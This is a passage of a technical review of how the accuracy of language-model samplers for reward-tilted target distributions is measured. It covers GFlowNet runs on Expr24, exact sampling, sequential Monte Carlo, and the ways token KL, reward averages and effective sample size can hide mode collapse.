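| Replay | Objective | Accuracy | Distinct solutions | Coverage | Forward token KL | Reverse token KL | Token JS |
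|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | PPO | 0.003 | 1 | 0.000 | – | – | – |
| none | GRPO | 0.002 | 1 | 0.000 | – | – | – |
| PRT | TB | 0.999 | 103.7 | 0.016 | 7.803 | 1.105 | 0.292 |
| PRT | SubTB | 0.311 | 292.0 | 0.046 | 0.672 | 0.424 | 0.107 |
| PRT | RapTB | 0.992 | 129.3 | 0.020 | 5.538 | 0.908 | 0.230 |
| RP | TB | 1.000 | 5.3 | 0.001 | 11.403 | 1.297 | 0.339 |
| RP | SubTB | 0.229 | 324.7 | 0.051 | 0.865 | 0.455 | 0.109 |
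| RP | RapTB | 0.991 | 246.7 | 0.039 | 4.480 | 0.561 | 0.147 |
| SubM | TB | 0.996 | 642.0 | 0.100 | 0.441 | 0.182 | 0.049 |
| SubM | SubTB | 0.061 | 331.3 | 0.052 | 0.286 | 0.149 | 0.040 |
| SubM | RapTB | 0.994 | 1337.3 | 0.209 | 0.623 | 0.169 | 0.048 |
| Oracle | TB | 0.919 | 5198.0 | 0.812 | 0.066 | 0.062 | 0.016 |
| Oracle | SubTB | 0.006 | 35.7 | 0.006 | 1.491 | 0.266 | 0.071 |
| Oracle | RapTB | 0.945 | 5220.7 | 0.816 | 0.056 | 0.052 | 0.013 |

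The coverage figures use the number of draws, 6,400, as their denominator, but there are many more solutions than that. With oracle replay, TB generated about 5,880 correct expressions, of which 5,198 were different. If there were fewer than about 23,000 solutions, even perfectly uniform draws would repeat more often than that. A coverage of 0.209 therefore corresponds to less than 6% of all solutions. If there were 23,000 solutions, an exact uniform sampler would score only about 0.87.

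Accuracy does not measure mode coverage. All 6,400 expressions sampled by TB with reward-prioritized replay were correct, but only about five were distinct. The forward token KL of 11.4 does reflect the lost coverage. A token that appears at a given position even once in 6,400 draws has a log-ratio of at most log 6,400, or 8.8, so the average can reach 11.4 only if many tokens never appeared at positions where the solution list has them.

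PPO and GRPO found one solution each, which Wang and colleagues interpret as collapse to a single mode. But with accuracies of 0.3% and 0.2%, these runs mostly failed to find any solution, so they are poor evidence about how reinforcement learning divides probability among solutions it has found.

With oracle replay, which put the solutions in the training data, the same model trained with the same TB loss went from 5 distinct solutions to about 5,200. The model can spread its probability widely, so the narrow replay data must explain most of TB's collapse. RapTB's lead over TB with oracle replay comes from its accuracy, since it found 23 more solutions but needed about 170 more correct expressions to do so.

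### What token frequencies miss

To compute the divergences in the Expr24 table, Wang and colleagues discarded the incorrect expressions, counted how often each token appeared at each position in the remaining ones, compared these frequencies with those in the solution list, and averaged the result over positions. The resulting divergences differ from the true KL(q‖σ) and KL(σ‖q) in three ways, each of which affects how to read the table.

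The solution list counts every solution once, whereas σ weights solutions by their probability under the base model. A perfect sampler of σ would therefore not score zero unless the base model gave all solutions equal probability. The same difference affects the coverage column. RapTB with submodular replay produced each of its solutions almost five times on average, which could be a failure, or could be correct if the base model gives some solutions much higher probability than others. This is easy to check with the list. Running the base model once on each solution gives σ, which can be used to calculate how many distinct solutions a perfect sampler would produce in 6,400 draws.

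The divergence is computed after discarding incorrect expressions, so it doesn't reflect low accuracy. Among the submodular runs, SubTB has the lowest divergence in all three columns, but 94% of its expressions are incorrect. Since σ gives incorrect expressions almost no probability, the total variation distance between this sampler and σ is at least 0.94. The cause seems to be a fault in how SubTB learns when to stop. In the run with reward-prioritized replay, the average log-probability of stopping where its expressions ended was −79.6, compared with −0.07 for RapTB. Restricting SubTB to prefixes of the text and restoring the learned log Z brought accuracy back to 99.9%.

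Token frequencies also ignore how tokens combine. For example, the sum 7+8+9 has six orderings. A sampler that writes only 7+8+9, 8+9+7 and 9+7+8, equally often, puts each digit at each position a third of the time, the same as a sampler that writes all six equally often. Its token KL is therefore zero in both directions, even though it never writes the other three orderings.

This helps explain the comparison between the two best methods that don't need the answers. With submodular replay, RapTB found twice as many solutions as TB, but its forward token KL was worse, 0.623 against 0.441. Both gaps are far wider than the confidence intervals, so they are unlikely to be noise between seeds. A sampler can find more combinations of tokens while leaving out a few tokens at certain positions. The calculation replaces a frequency of zero with 10^−9, so one missing token that should appear 5% of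 the time adds 0.05 × log(0.05/10^−9) = 0.89 nats at its position, or 0.1 nats to an average over nine positions. Two such omissions would account for the whole difference in KL. We can't tell from either column which of the two samplers is closer to σ.

### Grids with known peaks

Sinha and colleagues tested their correction to GRPO on a grid task with a known target distribution, without a language model. The agent starts at a corner, increases one coordinate at a time, and stops when it chooses. The reward has 2^n equally high peaks in n dimensions, and the target distribution is proportional to the reward. All the methods also used an entropy bonus to encourage exploration.

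On the two-dimensional grid, the reported ℓ1 distance from the target was 0.028 for both GRPO and the flow-based method FlowRL, and 0.003 for the corrected method, IPS-GRPO. In four dimensions, it was 0.00052 for both GRPO and FlowRL, and 0.00037 for IPS-GRPO.

The published numbers are probably averages over grid cells. They cannot be ordinary sums of absolute differences, because GRPO put most of its probability on one of the four peaks in two dimensions. That peak has at most a quarter of the target probability, so the sum would be at least 0.5. A four-dimensional grid has many more cells, which lowers the average whatever the sampler does, so the numbers are comparable only within the same grid. Within each grid, the correction removed 89% of the error in two dimensions and 29% in four. The pictures of full recovery come from the two-dimensional grid.

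GRPO also had a different target, since its optimum with an entropy bonus of weight α is proportional to exp(r/α), not to r. But both targets give equal peaks equal probability, so concentrating on one peak is a failure under either.

### Comparing only the rewards

When there are too many possible outputs to count how often each one occurs, researchers often compare rewards instead. Some earlier work on GFlowNets reported the average reward of the samples and treated higher values as better. Morozov and colleagues object that a sampler stuck on the highest-reward mode still gets a high average, as the policy that always writes "turn on the fan" does. The samples' average reward should match the target's, so an average that is too high is as much an error as one that is too low.

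Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training*, measured the distance between the sampler's average reward and the target's. Their target is proportional to a reward R, so its average reward is Σ R(x)²/Z, where Z = Σ R(x). This can be calculated exactly when the set is small enough to list. They also compared the whole distribution of sampled rewards with the target's, using the Anderson–Darling statistic, which adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative curves and gives extra weight to the extremes. It closely tracked the error in the average, with a median coefficient of determination of 0.87.

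Their samplers mostly erred by putting too much probability on poor strings, the opposite of collapse. One task asked for DNA strings of length 8, with laboratory measurements of protein binding as the reward. A standard TB sampler drew 800,000 strings in training, about twelve for every possible string, and its average reward still settled at 98.0% of the target's. On a similar task with strings of length 10 and a different protein, it reached only 78.3%. Researchers could not detect this shortfall without knowing the target's average.

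Shen and colleagues also criticize a measure used in earlier work, the rank correlation between a sampler's log-probabilities and the rewards. Any sampler that ranks the objects correctly gets a perfect score, so squaring every target probability and rescaling to sum to 1 would leave the score unchanged while making the distribution more concentrated.

Tests on rewards can also miss errors because, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, the averages can agree even if every individual probability is wrong. In the toy case, a sampler could write the two window texts with their correct probabilities, 0.25 and 0.15, and write about the fan the remaining 60% of the time, never about the blinds. Rewards of 0 and 1.79 would still occur exactly as often as under σ, so both the average and the full distribution of rewards would be correct. Under a yes-or-no potential, the distribution of rewards contains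 only the accuracy, so these tests would have given TB's five expressions a perfect result.

Morozov and colleagues used a finer grouping for permutations of 20 items, of which there are 2.4 × 10^18. Their reward is exp(k/2), where k is the number of items in their original place. The number of permutations with a given k is a standard formula, C(20, k) × D(20 − k), where D(m) counts the arrangements of m items with none in its place. So Z is a sum of 21 terms,

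Z = Σ_k C(20, k) D(20 − k) exp(k/2)

and the same terms give the target probability of each k. Morozov and colleagues compared these probabilities with frequencies in 100,000 samples, along with the average reward and the learned value of log Z. The comparison is exact at the level of groups and says nothing about what happens inside them. A sampler that knew just 20 permutations, one for each possible k, could pass the test on frequencies perfectly.

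### How many draws a comparison needs

Even an exact sampler doesn't reproduce its own distribution in a finite number of draws. Suppose there are K equally likely outcomes and n draws. The frequency of each outcome differs from 1/K by about √(2/π) × √(1/(Kn)) on average. Adding this up over K outcomes and halving it gives

expected total variation ≈ 0.40 × √(K/n)

With 1,000 outcomes and 10,000 draws, a perfect sampler would show a measured distance of 0.13.

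Estimated KL divergences have a similar bias. The plug-in estimate treats the observed frequencies f as the sampler's true probabilities. When f is close to the true distribution p, KL(f‖p) is approximately half the sum of (f − p)²/p. With n samples from an exact sampler, each (f − p)² averages p(1 − p)/n, so the estimate for K outcomes averages about (K − 1)/(2n), even though the true divergence is zero. The table gives the values for an exact sampler with 1,000 equally likely outcomes.

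| Draws | Total variation | Plug-in reverse KL (nats) | Outcomes never drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0 |

The bias is negligible for most rows of Expr24, because each position has only a few possible tokens and thousands of correct draws. SubTB with oracle replay is an exception because it had only about 38 correct expressions. With single digits and four operators, its bias is around 0.08 nats, nearly a third of its reported reverse KL of 0.266.

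*Sample What You Say* corrects for finite draws by reporting "excess" total variation, which is the measured distance minus the average distance of a simulated perfect sampler with the same number of draws. An excess near zero means the sampler is indistinguishable from a perfect one by this measure. A positive excess understates the true distance. For example, if a sampler produces half of the 1,000 outcomes 40% too often and the other half 40% too rarely, the true distance is 0.20. With 10,000 draws, the measured distance averages about 0.22, because random errors partly cancel the real ones instead of adding to them. Subtracting the perfect sampler's average of 0.13 leaves an excess of 0.09.

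Zero counts are another problem for forward KL. If one outcome never appears in the draws, the plug-in estimate is infinite, even if the sampler can produce that outcome and the draws missed it by chance. Researchers avoid this by smoothing, which replaces each zero with a small number, but the choice of number can largely determine the result. Suppose a sampler never produces half of 1,000 equally likely outcomes and produces the others evenly. Its true forward KL is infinite, but adding 10^−9 to each frequency gives an estimate of about 6.6 nats, and adding 10^−6 gives about 3.1. Another common method, adding one to every count, gives about 0.9 with 10,000 draws and about 3.1 with a million. Smoothed values are comparable only when the smoothing and the number of draws are the same.

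With a complete list, none of this is necessary. A language model can report the exact probability q(y) of any text given to it, so one pass per solution gives both sides of the comparison. If σ is zero off the list, then

total variation = Σ_y max(0, σ(y) − q(y))

with the sum taken over the listed solutions only. Wrong texts need no separate treatment, since any probability that the sampler spends on them is missing from the solutions. The forward KL follows from the same numbers. The probabilities must include the effects of any grammar or temperature used when sampling, but there is no sampling error and nothing to smooth. *Sample What You Say* includes a calculation of this kind for 27 targets with at most 12 outcomes each. The untrained model's median distance from the stated distribution was 0.37, and training reduced it to 0.09. For Expr24, with a small model and at most nine tokens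 per solution, the same calculation would be cheap, and it would replace the three columns of token divergences with the quantities they stand for.

### From nine tokens to long text

Samplers that succeed on a small task often fail on a larger version of it. Morozov and colleagues trained a sampler on permutations of 8 items with a loss that measured mismatches in flow directly. Its frequencies for k, the number of items in their original positions, had a summed error of 0.031. On 20 items, the same loss gave an error of 0.452. The average reward was 34% too low, and the learned log Z was off by 42.98, the entire value of log Z. Uniform random permutations would give almost exactly these numbers, so the sampler had learned practically nothing about the reward. A loss based on the logarithms of flows, with a small penalty on total flow, kept the error on 20 items at or below 0.017, an improvement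 whose size could not have been predicted from the results on 8 items.

Small tasks can also have symmetries that hide a sampler's faults. SVS, a third Markov chain method that Du and colleagues examined, divides the embedding space into one region per token and assumes that all regions have the same volume under a bell curve. With two tokens at −1 and +1, the regions are mirror images, so the assumption holds and SVS samples the toy target correctly. In a real language model, the assumption is false and SVS samples from the wrong distribution.

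Length adds a further difficulty. KL divergence adds up over tokens, so a per-token error that hardly matters in Expr24 could be severe in an essay. An error of 0.01 nats per token comes to 0.09 nats in a nine-token expression but 10 nats in a 1,000-token text, the same divergence as if the sampler had kept only 1/22,000 of the target's probability mass.

Finding the modes is also much easier in a small task. The grammar of Expr24 rules out most nonsense before training begins, and oracle replay can supply any solutions the sampler missed. Long natural text has no complete list of solutions, although researchers can sample the targets of some larger models exactly without one. Long text also has no obvious rule for what counts as one mode. Expr24 treats 3×8 and 8×3 as two solutions because they are different strings, and by that rule every rewording of a sentence would be a new mode.

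## Large language models tested against targets that can be sampled exactly

A researcher who can draw exact samples from the target σ does not need a complete list of solutions. A set of 100 such samples has a 95% chance of including a mode with 3% of the target probability, even if the sampler under test never reaches that mode. But anyone who could sample σ easily would usually not need the sampler under test. Researchers therefore either draw a small number of exact samples with a slow method or start from a known answer and construct the task to fit it.

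### Where exact samples come from

Rejection sampling needs a known upper bound M on the potential φ. M = 1 works for yes-or-no potentials, and also when φ is itself a probability, such as a classifier's estimate that a story is toxic. On average, it takes M/Z draws to get one accepted text, which is one divided by the acceptance rate. Zhao and colleagues sampled from a small story-writing model, targeting stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic, and found that exact samples could take hundreds of thousands of draws. Using the classifier's probability as φ made rejection practical, because mildly toxic stories then had some chance of being accepted. Raising that probability to the tenth power made exact sampling impractical again, because M is still 1 but a story rated 50% likely to be toxic is accepted only about once in 1,000 times.

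Drawing from a trained sampler q instead of the base model would raise the acceptance rate, but M must then be an upper bound on the weight p0(y)φ(y)/q(y), and that bound is usually unknown. Estimating M from q's draws is risky because the weight is largest in modes that q rarely samples. In the toy case of cooling a room, q2 rarely produces texts about the blinds, so a hundred draws may well include none. Every other text has weight 1.41, so that would be the largest weight observed. With M = 1.41, the rejection step accepts every draw and returns q2's own distribution.

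Grammar constraints allow a more efficient exact method, because software can often check after each token whether a valid ending is still possible. After each draw, the sampler in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* finds all the next tokens that would have broken the grammar at each position in the text. It then removes the probability of those continuations from later draws. Valid texts keep their relative probabilities, so the accepted ones still follow σ exactly. On an XML-writing task, the method needed 440 draws to collect 100 valid files, while plain rejection sampling failed to collect 100 in 2,000 draws. The method helps less when errors appear late. If token 20 must be one particular word, each rejected text removes only the errors that follow one of the many possible 19-token beginnings. On one SQL task, no exact method collected 100 valid scripts from the Qwen models in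 2,000 draws.

Joint simulation works when φ(y) is the probability of some observation o given the text y, so that σ is the posterior distribution over texts. The researcher draws y from the base model and then draws o given y. The probability of the pair factors in two ways:

p0(y) p(o | y) = p(o) σ(y | o)

The right-hand side shows that y is an exact sample from the target matching whichever o was drawn. Zhao and colleagues applied this to infilling, where the model must write 15 tokens that lead into a given continuation of 10 tokens. They sampled 25 tokens from the base model in the ordinary way and treated the last 10 as the given continuation, which makes the first 15 an exact sample from the matching target. Every draw can be used, and they collected 2,000 continuations this way to estimate KL divergences. They also used a single exact sample to bound log Z from above.

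The drawback is that the researcher cannot choose the observation, because keeping only the draws that match a chosen one is rejection sampling again. A ten-token continuation also rarely comes up twice, so each has just one exact solution. Suppose every continuation has two equally probable kinds of lead-in and a sampler always misses one of them. No single continuation could show both kinds, but about half of the 2,000 exact solutions would be of the missing kind, so the fault would be visible in the average.

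Prompt switching needs neither a ceiling nor an observation. The target is the same language model under a different prompt. Let P(y | A) be the model's probability of text y after prompt A, and set

p0(y) = P(y | A) and φ(y) = P(y | B) / P(y | A)

The product p0(y)φ(y) is P(y | B), so Z = 1 and prompting the model with B gives exact samples from σ. The ideal twist for a prefix s is ψ(s) = P(s | B)/P(s | A), which takes two passes through the model to compute. A researcher can therefore give SMC this ideal twist or degrade it by a chosen amount.

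### An early test against a prompted model

Forristal, Mireshghallah and colleagues had already used a prompted model as a known target in *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (2023). They asked LLaMA-7B to paraphrase a 13-token sentence and took its distribution over answers as the target. Their Markov chain uses another language model, Flan-T5-XXL, to propose rewrites of the whole sentence. They compared it with an earlier chain that changes one token per step. Each method produced 100 texts, with 10 steps per text for the rewriting chain and 130 for the one-token chain. The average log-probability of the rewriting chain's texts under LLaMA was closer to that of 1,000 exact samples.

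An empirical test was necessary because the rewriting chain has no guarantee of converging to its target. The correct acceptance rule uses the probability of proposing the old text from the new one. Flan-T5 often returned its input unchanged, which slowed the chain, so Forristal and colleagues substituted the probability of proposing the old text from itself. This makes changes more likely to be accepted but removes the guarantee that the chain's long-run distribution is σ. The test could detect only some of the resulting errors, because it reduced each text to one number. For example, a chain that produced the same paraphrase 100 times would have matched the average if that paraphrase had a typical probability.

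### Sequential Monte Carlo on the prompt-switching task

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, used prompt switching to study what makes SMC inaccurate. They first proved a bound that depends on two quantities. The first, C, is the largest factor by which the target raises the base model's probability of any next token. The second measures the error of the twist. Let σ_h be the true distribution of the first h tokens under σ, and σ̂_h the distribution proportional to p0(s)ψ̂(s), where ψ̂ is the twist actually in use. The χ² divergence between them is

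χ²(σ_h‖σ̂_h) = Σ_s σ_h(s)²/σ̂_h(s) − 1

which is zero when they agree and very large when σ̂_h nearly omits something that σ_h contains. For texts of H tokens and N particles, the total variation distance between SMC's output and σ is at most

√(C/N) × (H + Σ_{h=1}^{H−1} √χ²(σ_h‖σ̂_h))

With 64 tokens and 32 particles, the bound is at least 64/√32 ≈ 11, even for a perfect twist and a base model that equals the target. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative at this scale. The experiments test a weaker claim, that the two quantities predict which runs are less accurate.

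All the prompt-switching runs described here in detail used Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters. To isolate the effect of the twist, Golowich and colleagues made prompts A and B identical, for instance a request for a scene in which a dragon negotiates peace. The potential is then 1 for every text, and plain generation from the base model would be exact. They gave SMC a misleading twist that favored a different style, such as a news article:

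ψ̂(s) = [P(s | style prompt) / P(s | B)]^(α(1 − h/H))

Here h is the length of the prefix s, and α sets the strength of the distortion. The exponent shrinks to zero as the text grows, so the final step uses the correct potential. Fifty style prompts gave 50 twists of varying accuracy. For each twist, Golowich and colleagues ran SMC 200 times with 32 particles to generate 64 tokens.

Their estimates of the χ² divergence were too noisy to use, so they instead estimated KL(σ_h‖σ̂_h) halfway through the text. With α = 2, this KL divergence had a Pearson correlation of 0.81 with the sampling error across the 50 twists. Three other sets of prompts, and runs with α = 1, gave similar results.

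A second experiment, again with 50 instances and 32 particles, ran SMC with a perfect twist and varied the distance between the base model and the target. Prompt B now specified a particular style for the story, and the texts were 32 tokens long. The exact value of C was extremely large and practically impossible to compute, so Golowich and colleagues used KL(σ‖p0) per token as a stand-in. Sampling error again rose clearly with this measure. SMC isn't exact even with a perfect twist, because it still draws next tokens from the base model and then resamples a limited number of particles. Golowich and colleagues prove that, even with a perfect twist and C = 2, the number of particles may have to grow at least as fast as √H.

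They also compared methods on 50 combinations of prompts, using 2 to 128 particles. SMC had a lower sampling error than best-of-N and sequential importance sampling, and its error fell as the number of particles rose. Beating best-of-N is weak evidence that SMC samples accurately, because best-of-N moves toward a single extreme text as N grows. The comparison with sequential importance sampling is better evidence that resampling helps, since that method uses the same twist as SMC but never copies or drops partial texts.

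### What a few matching averages leave open

Even with σ known exactly, nobody can compute the KL divergence of SMC's output directly. The probability that SMC returns a given text is a sum over every possible set of particles. Golowich and colleagues therefore compare average log-probabilities, partly because they consider bounds on log Z too loose for this purpose. Their log-probability discrepancy is

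LPD(q, σ) = Σ_x Σ_{h=1}^{H} | E_q[log P(y_h | x, y_{<h})] − E_σ[log P(y_h | x, y_{<h})] |

where x runs over the prompts A and B, y_h is the token at position h, and y_{<h} is everything before it. For each prompt and position, the formula compares how probable the model finds the sampler's tokens, on average, with how probable it finds the target's.

If q equals σ, every difference is zero, so a discrepancy that clearly exceeds the sampling noise shows that the sampler is wrong. But a wrong sampler can also have a discrepancy of zero. The toy case is an example if each completion counts as a single token, with p0 and σ as its probabilities under the two prompts. The fan and the blinds are equally probable under each prompt, so the sampler that passed the reward tests by writing about the fan 60% of the time and never about the blinds also has a discrepancy of exactly zero, although its total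 variation distance from σ is 0.30.

Longer texts provide more averages, but still far too few to establish mode coverage. In the first experiment, A and B are the same prompt and there are 64 positions, which gives 64 averages to match. The second has two prompts and 32 positions, which also gives 64. By Carathéodory's theorem, some mixture of at most 65 texts reproduces any 64 averages of the target exactly, so a sampler that could produce only 65 different texts could score zero. Nothing in SMC steers it toward such a mixture, and the measure is reasonable for ranking runs that differ in one known cause of error. But a low score is not evidence that SMC covers the target's modes. The averages in the first experiment also leave out the style prompt toward which the twist pulls the texts. Adding it would take little computation and would test for the most likely error.

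The discrepancy also adds up absolute values, so random error alone makes it positive. With one text from each of 200 runs, an exact sampler's score, summed over 64 positions, would be about 3.6 times the standard deviation of a token's log-probability, even if the target's averages were known precisely. A perfect sampler would therefore also score above zero, although Golowich and colleagues cite positive values in all their experiments as a point in the measure's favor. Comparing two batches of exact samples would show how much of the score is noise, as the simulated perfect sampler in *Sample What You Say* does for total variation. Noise probably doesn't explain the correlation of 0.81, since it should be similar for all 50 twists.

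Other popular measures can also miss sampling errors. *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at each step. It replaces the trained network with exact probabilities, so any remaining error comes from the sampling procedure. Samplers with few steps were substantially biased, and the bias faded only as the number of steps approached the length of the text. Yet MAUVE, which compares two collections of texts through their embeddings, could stay high. Generative perplexity, which is based on the probability another language model assigns to the texts, could even improve when a sampler overproduced likely tokens.

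### Sampling accuracy and correct answers

Golowich and colleagues also ran SMC on Math500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The base model was a small Qwen2.5 model, and the potential was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The twist was a 7-billion-parameter model trained to grade partial solutions. When both methods returned their highest-graded solution, SMC with 32 particles was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems.

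They then varied the grader's temperature on ten of the problems to make its scores sharper or softer. At each temperature, they estimated the χ² divergence between σ_h and σ̂_h and measured how often a randomly chosen final particle was correct. A larger divergence often went with higher accuracy, the opposite of what their theory predicts. They suspect that sharper scores remove more of the wrong partial solutions but also lose some modes of the target, and that losing those modes makes the divergence very large.

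A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are three kinds of partial solution halfway through a problem. The last three columns give the share of each kind under σ_h and under two twists.

| Partial solution | Base model | Chance of a correct ending | σ_h | Soft twist | Sharp twist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common method | 30% | 80% | 69.6% | 45% | 97.9% |
| Rare method | 5% | 80% | 11.6% | 7% | 0.1% |
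| Flawed start | 65% | 10% | 18.8% | 48% | 2% |

If the base model finishes each solution without further steering, 46% of the solutions are correct with the soft twist and 79% with the sharp one. The sharp twist also raises the χ² divergence from 0.34 to 14.7, almost entirely because of the rare method. It is better for a student who needs one right answer, but worse for a researcher who wants to see every method.

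Despite the Math500 result, an exact sampler would be right every time, because every text in this σ is correct. As on Expr24, a sampler with low accuracy must be far from its target, but one with high accuracy may be far from it too. The χ² divergence here describes the twist partway through a text, and it can be large because of a mode that contributes little to accuracy. Golowich and colleagues conclude that a theory of such tasks should only require the sampler to cover some of the target's probability. The experiment used ten problems and one pair of models, so it is unclear how general the pattern is.

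Variety is useful in some tasks, such as fuzzing, where engineers feed a program many generated inputs to see how much of its code they exercise and whether anything breaks. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, generated the starting inputs with Llama-3.1-8B under a grammar. The usual method, greedy constrained decoding, blocks invalid tokens at each step. Every output is valid, but the probabilities are wrong because the method doesn't account for how likely each prefix is to lead to a valid ending. Their Markov chain starts from a text generated this way. At each step, it cuts the text at some point, regenerates the rest, and accepts or rejects the result so that the chain's distribution approaches σ.

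Inputs from the best version of the chain led the fuzzer to 33.7% of the branches in the database engine SQLite, compared with 28.3% for greedy decoding. However, among the three versions of the chain, those with lower KL divergence from the target covered fewer branches, although the differences were small. In *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, inputs from the exact sampler covered about 7,985 lines of code in an XML parser, compared with 7,965 for a Markov chain and 7,115 for greedy decoding. In writing database queries, the exact sampler was 57.8% accurate, the Markov chain 56.9% and greedy decoding 52.5%, with standard deviations of just over one percentage point. In these experiments, correcting the large distortion of greedy decoding clearly improved the results, but going from nearly exact to exact sampling made no measurable difference.

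### References pooled from the tested samplers

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues computed KL divergences using an approximation of the target rather than exact samples from it. On 36 smaller grammar tasks, which ask for short programs or parse trees, they drew 100 texts per method and approximated the target from all the texts that their Markov chains and ASAp, an earlier adaptive method, had produced. The base model gives the correct ratio of probabilities between any two texts in this pool, but making the pool's probabilities sum to 1 redistributes any target probability outside the pool among the texts inside it.

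Let m be the share of the target's probability that the pool contains. Each pooled text then has a reference probability of σ(y)/m. For a sampler q that writes only pooled texts,

KL(q‖σ_pool) = KL(q‖σ) − log(1/m)

The subtracted amount, log(1/m), is exactly the reverse KL of a sampler that drops everything outside the pool and keeps the rest in proportion. That sampler scores zero against the pooled reference. If no method in the toy case wrote about the blinds, the pool would contain the other three completions, and the reference would be q1, the sampler that never writes about the blinds. The reverse KL of q1 would fall from 0.357 to zero, and its forward KL from infinity to zero.

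The pool lowers every sampler's measured reverse KL by the same constant, so it still ranks them correctly. But the measured values don't show how far any sampler is from σ, and their ratios are distorted. If two samplers have true divergences of 3 and 2 nats and the pool holds half of the target's probability mass, the measured values are 2.3 and 1.3, and the ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.8. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues report that their best chain reduced the divergence by a factor of 5.07 relative to greedy decoding, but the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of that factor.

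Pooling more samplers helps only if they miss different modes. Here, both the Markov chains and ASAp generate text by constrained decoding. If constrained decoding rarely produces a mode's opening tokens, that mode is likely to be rare in every run, so more runs of the same methods may not add it to the pool.

Another approach measures the divergence from the unconstrained base model, as *AdapTrack* (2025) does for a method of decoding under constraints. For a yes-or-no potential and a sampler that writes only valid texts, KL(q‖p0) = KL(q‖σ) + log(1/Z), so the samplers again keep their order. This is true of exact probabilities, but the benchmarks estimate q from the frequencies of the sampled texts. If 100 draws are all different, each has a frequency of 1/100, and the estimate becomes

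−(average of log p0(y)) − log 100

This number falls whenever a sampler produces more probable texts, whether or not it covers the target. Producing one text 100 times instead of 100 different texts would, by itself, raise the number by only log 100, or 4.6 nats. If the repeated text were 5 nats more probable than the average target text, the collapsed sampler would score better than an exact sampler whose 100 draws were all different. Long programs can easily differ in log-probability by more than that. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* uses the same estimate to compare methods.

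Exact samples from an independent source would reveal a mode that all the tested samplers miss. Where rejection sampling is practical, a researcher can use it to draw 100 valid texts, sort them into modes, and calculate the fraction that belong to modes none of the other samplers produced. This fraction directly estimates the share of the target that those samplers miss. If it is zero, the missing share is below 3% with 95% confidence.

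## Importance weights and effective sample size

Drawing exact samples from most tilted targets takes too much computation, so researchers usually check a sampler using its own draws. If the sampler matches σ, the importance weights w(y) = p0(y)φ(y)/q(y) all equal Z, so uneven weights prove a mismatch. The effective sample size (ESS) summarizes how uneven the weights are, but a high ESS doesn't prove that the sampler matches σ.

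### Where the formula comes from

Suppose a researcher wants the average of some quantity f(y) over the target, such as the share of texts that mention a fan. With n draws from q, the weighted estimate is

Σ w_i f(y_i) / Σ w_i

Treat the weights as fixed numbers and the values f(y_i) as independent, each with variance s². The estimate then has variance s² Σw_i² / (Σw_i)². A plain average of m exact samples has variance s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

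ESS = (Σw_i)² / Σw_i²

A hundred equal weights have an ESS of 100. If one weight dwarfs the others, the ESS is close to 1.

As n grows, the average weight approaches Z, and the average squared weight approaches Z² times the sum of σ(y)²/q(y). That sum is 1 + χ²(σ‖q), where χ² is the divergence that Golowich and colleagues used in their error bound for SMC. So for large n

ESS ≈ n / (1 + χ²(σ‖q))

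*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) derives both a sufficient and a necessary number of draws from the same quantity, 1 + χ².

In the toy case of cooling a room, the sampler q2 writes about the blinds 1% of the time instead of 30%. Its weights are 60 for the blinds and 1.41 for everything else, and

1 + χ²(σ‖q2) = 0.7²/0.99 + 0.3²/0.01 = 0.495 + 9 = 9.495

so its ESS is 10.5% of n. Nearly all of the loss comes from the blinds.

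The derivation assumes that f is unrelated to the weights, which is often false. q2's weighted estimate of how often the target mentions blinds has the same large-sample variance as an estimate from 4.7% as many exact samples. For mentions of windows, the figure is 15.2%, so a single ESS can't be right for both estimates.

### Other ways to summarize the weights

Mousavi and Elvira (2026), in *Beyond Effective Sample Size*, describe two alternatives. Both use the normalized weights W_i = w_i/Σw:

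perplexity = exp(−Σ W_i log W_i)

maximum-weight ESS = 1 / max W_i

Like the standard ESS, the perplexity and the maximum-weight ESS equal n when the weights are equal and 1 when one draw has all the weight. The three measures differ in between. If only one of 100 draws from q2 mentions the blinds, that draw has 30% of the total weight. The standard ESS is then 10.5, the perplexity 46 and the maximum-weight ESS 3.3.

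The perplexity approaches n × exp(−KL(σ‖q)) as n grows, so it carries the same information as the forward KL. For q2 the forward KL is 0.778 nats, and 100 × exp(−0.778) is again 46. The standard ESS is much lower because it depends on χ², which squares the ratio of σ to q, while KL takes its logarithm.

### Equal weights from an incomplete sampler

None of these formulas solves the main problem, which is that draws from a sampler can only measure how well it matches σ among the texts it writes. The sampler q1 never writes about the blinds, but it matches σ perfectly among the texts it does write, so they all have the same weight, 1.4. Its ESS is therefore 100% for any number of draws, although it misses 30% of the target. By the population formula its ESS should be zero, because χ² is infinite when q is zero somewhere that σ is not.

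With q2, the ESS of a 100-draw batch depends on whether the batch happens to contain any blinds. The 37% of batches that contain none have an ESS of 100%, and nearly all the others have an ESS of 9% to 11%. Averaging the ESS over many batches gives about 43%, four times the true value, so it is better to pool the draws and calculate the ESS once.

The same thing happens with trained neural samplers. In *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, Xu (2026) trained normalizing flows on a target with eight separate peaks in 16 dimensions. Normalizing flows are networks that turn random noise into samples and can also compute the probability density of any sample. Flows that reached only two of the peaks had an ESS of 0.91 to 0.97 while missing 78% to 87% of the target's probability. Xu also proves that if a sampler's log-probabilities are within δ of the correct values inside the region it reaches,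 after rescaling σ to that region, its ESS is at least exp(−4δ). An error of 2% therefore guarantees an ESS above 0.92, however much of the target lies outside that region. Feng, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation*, call this kind of high ESS a "fake ESS" and report ESS together with a separate measure of coverage.

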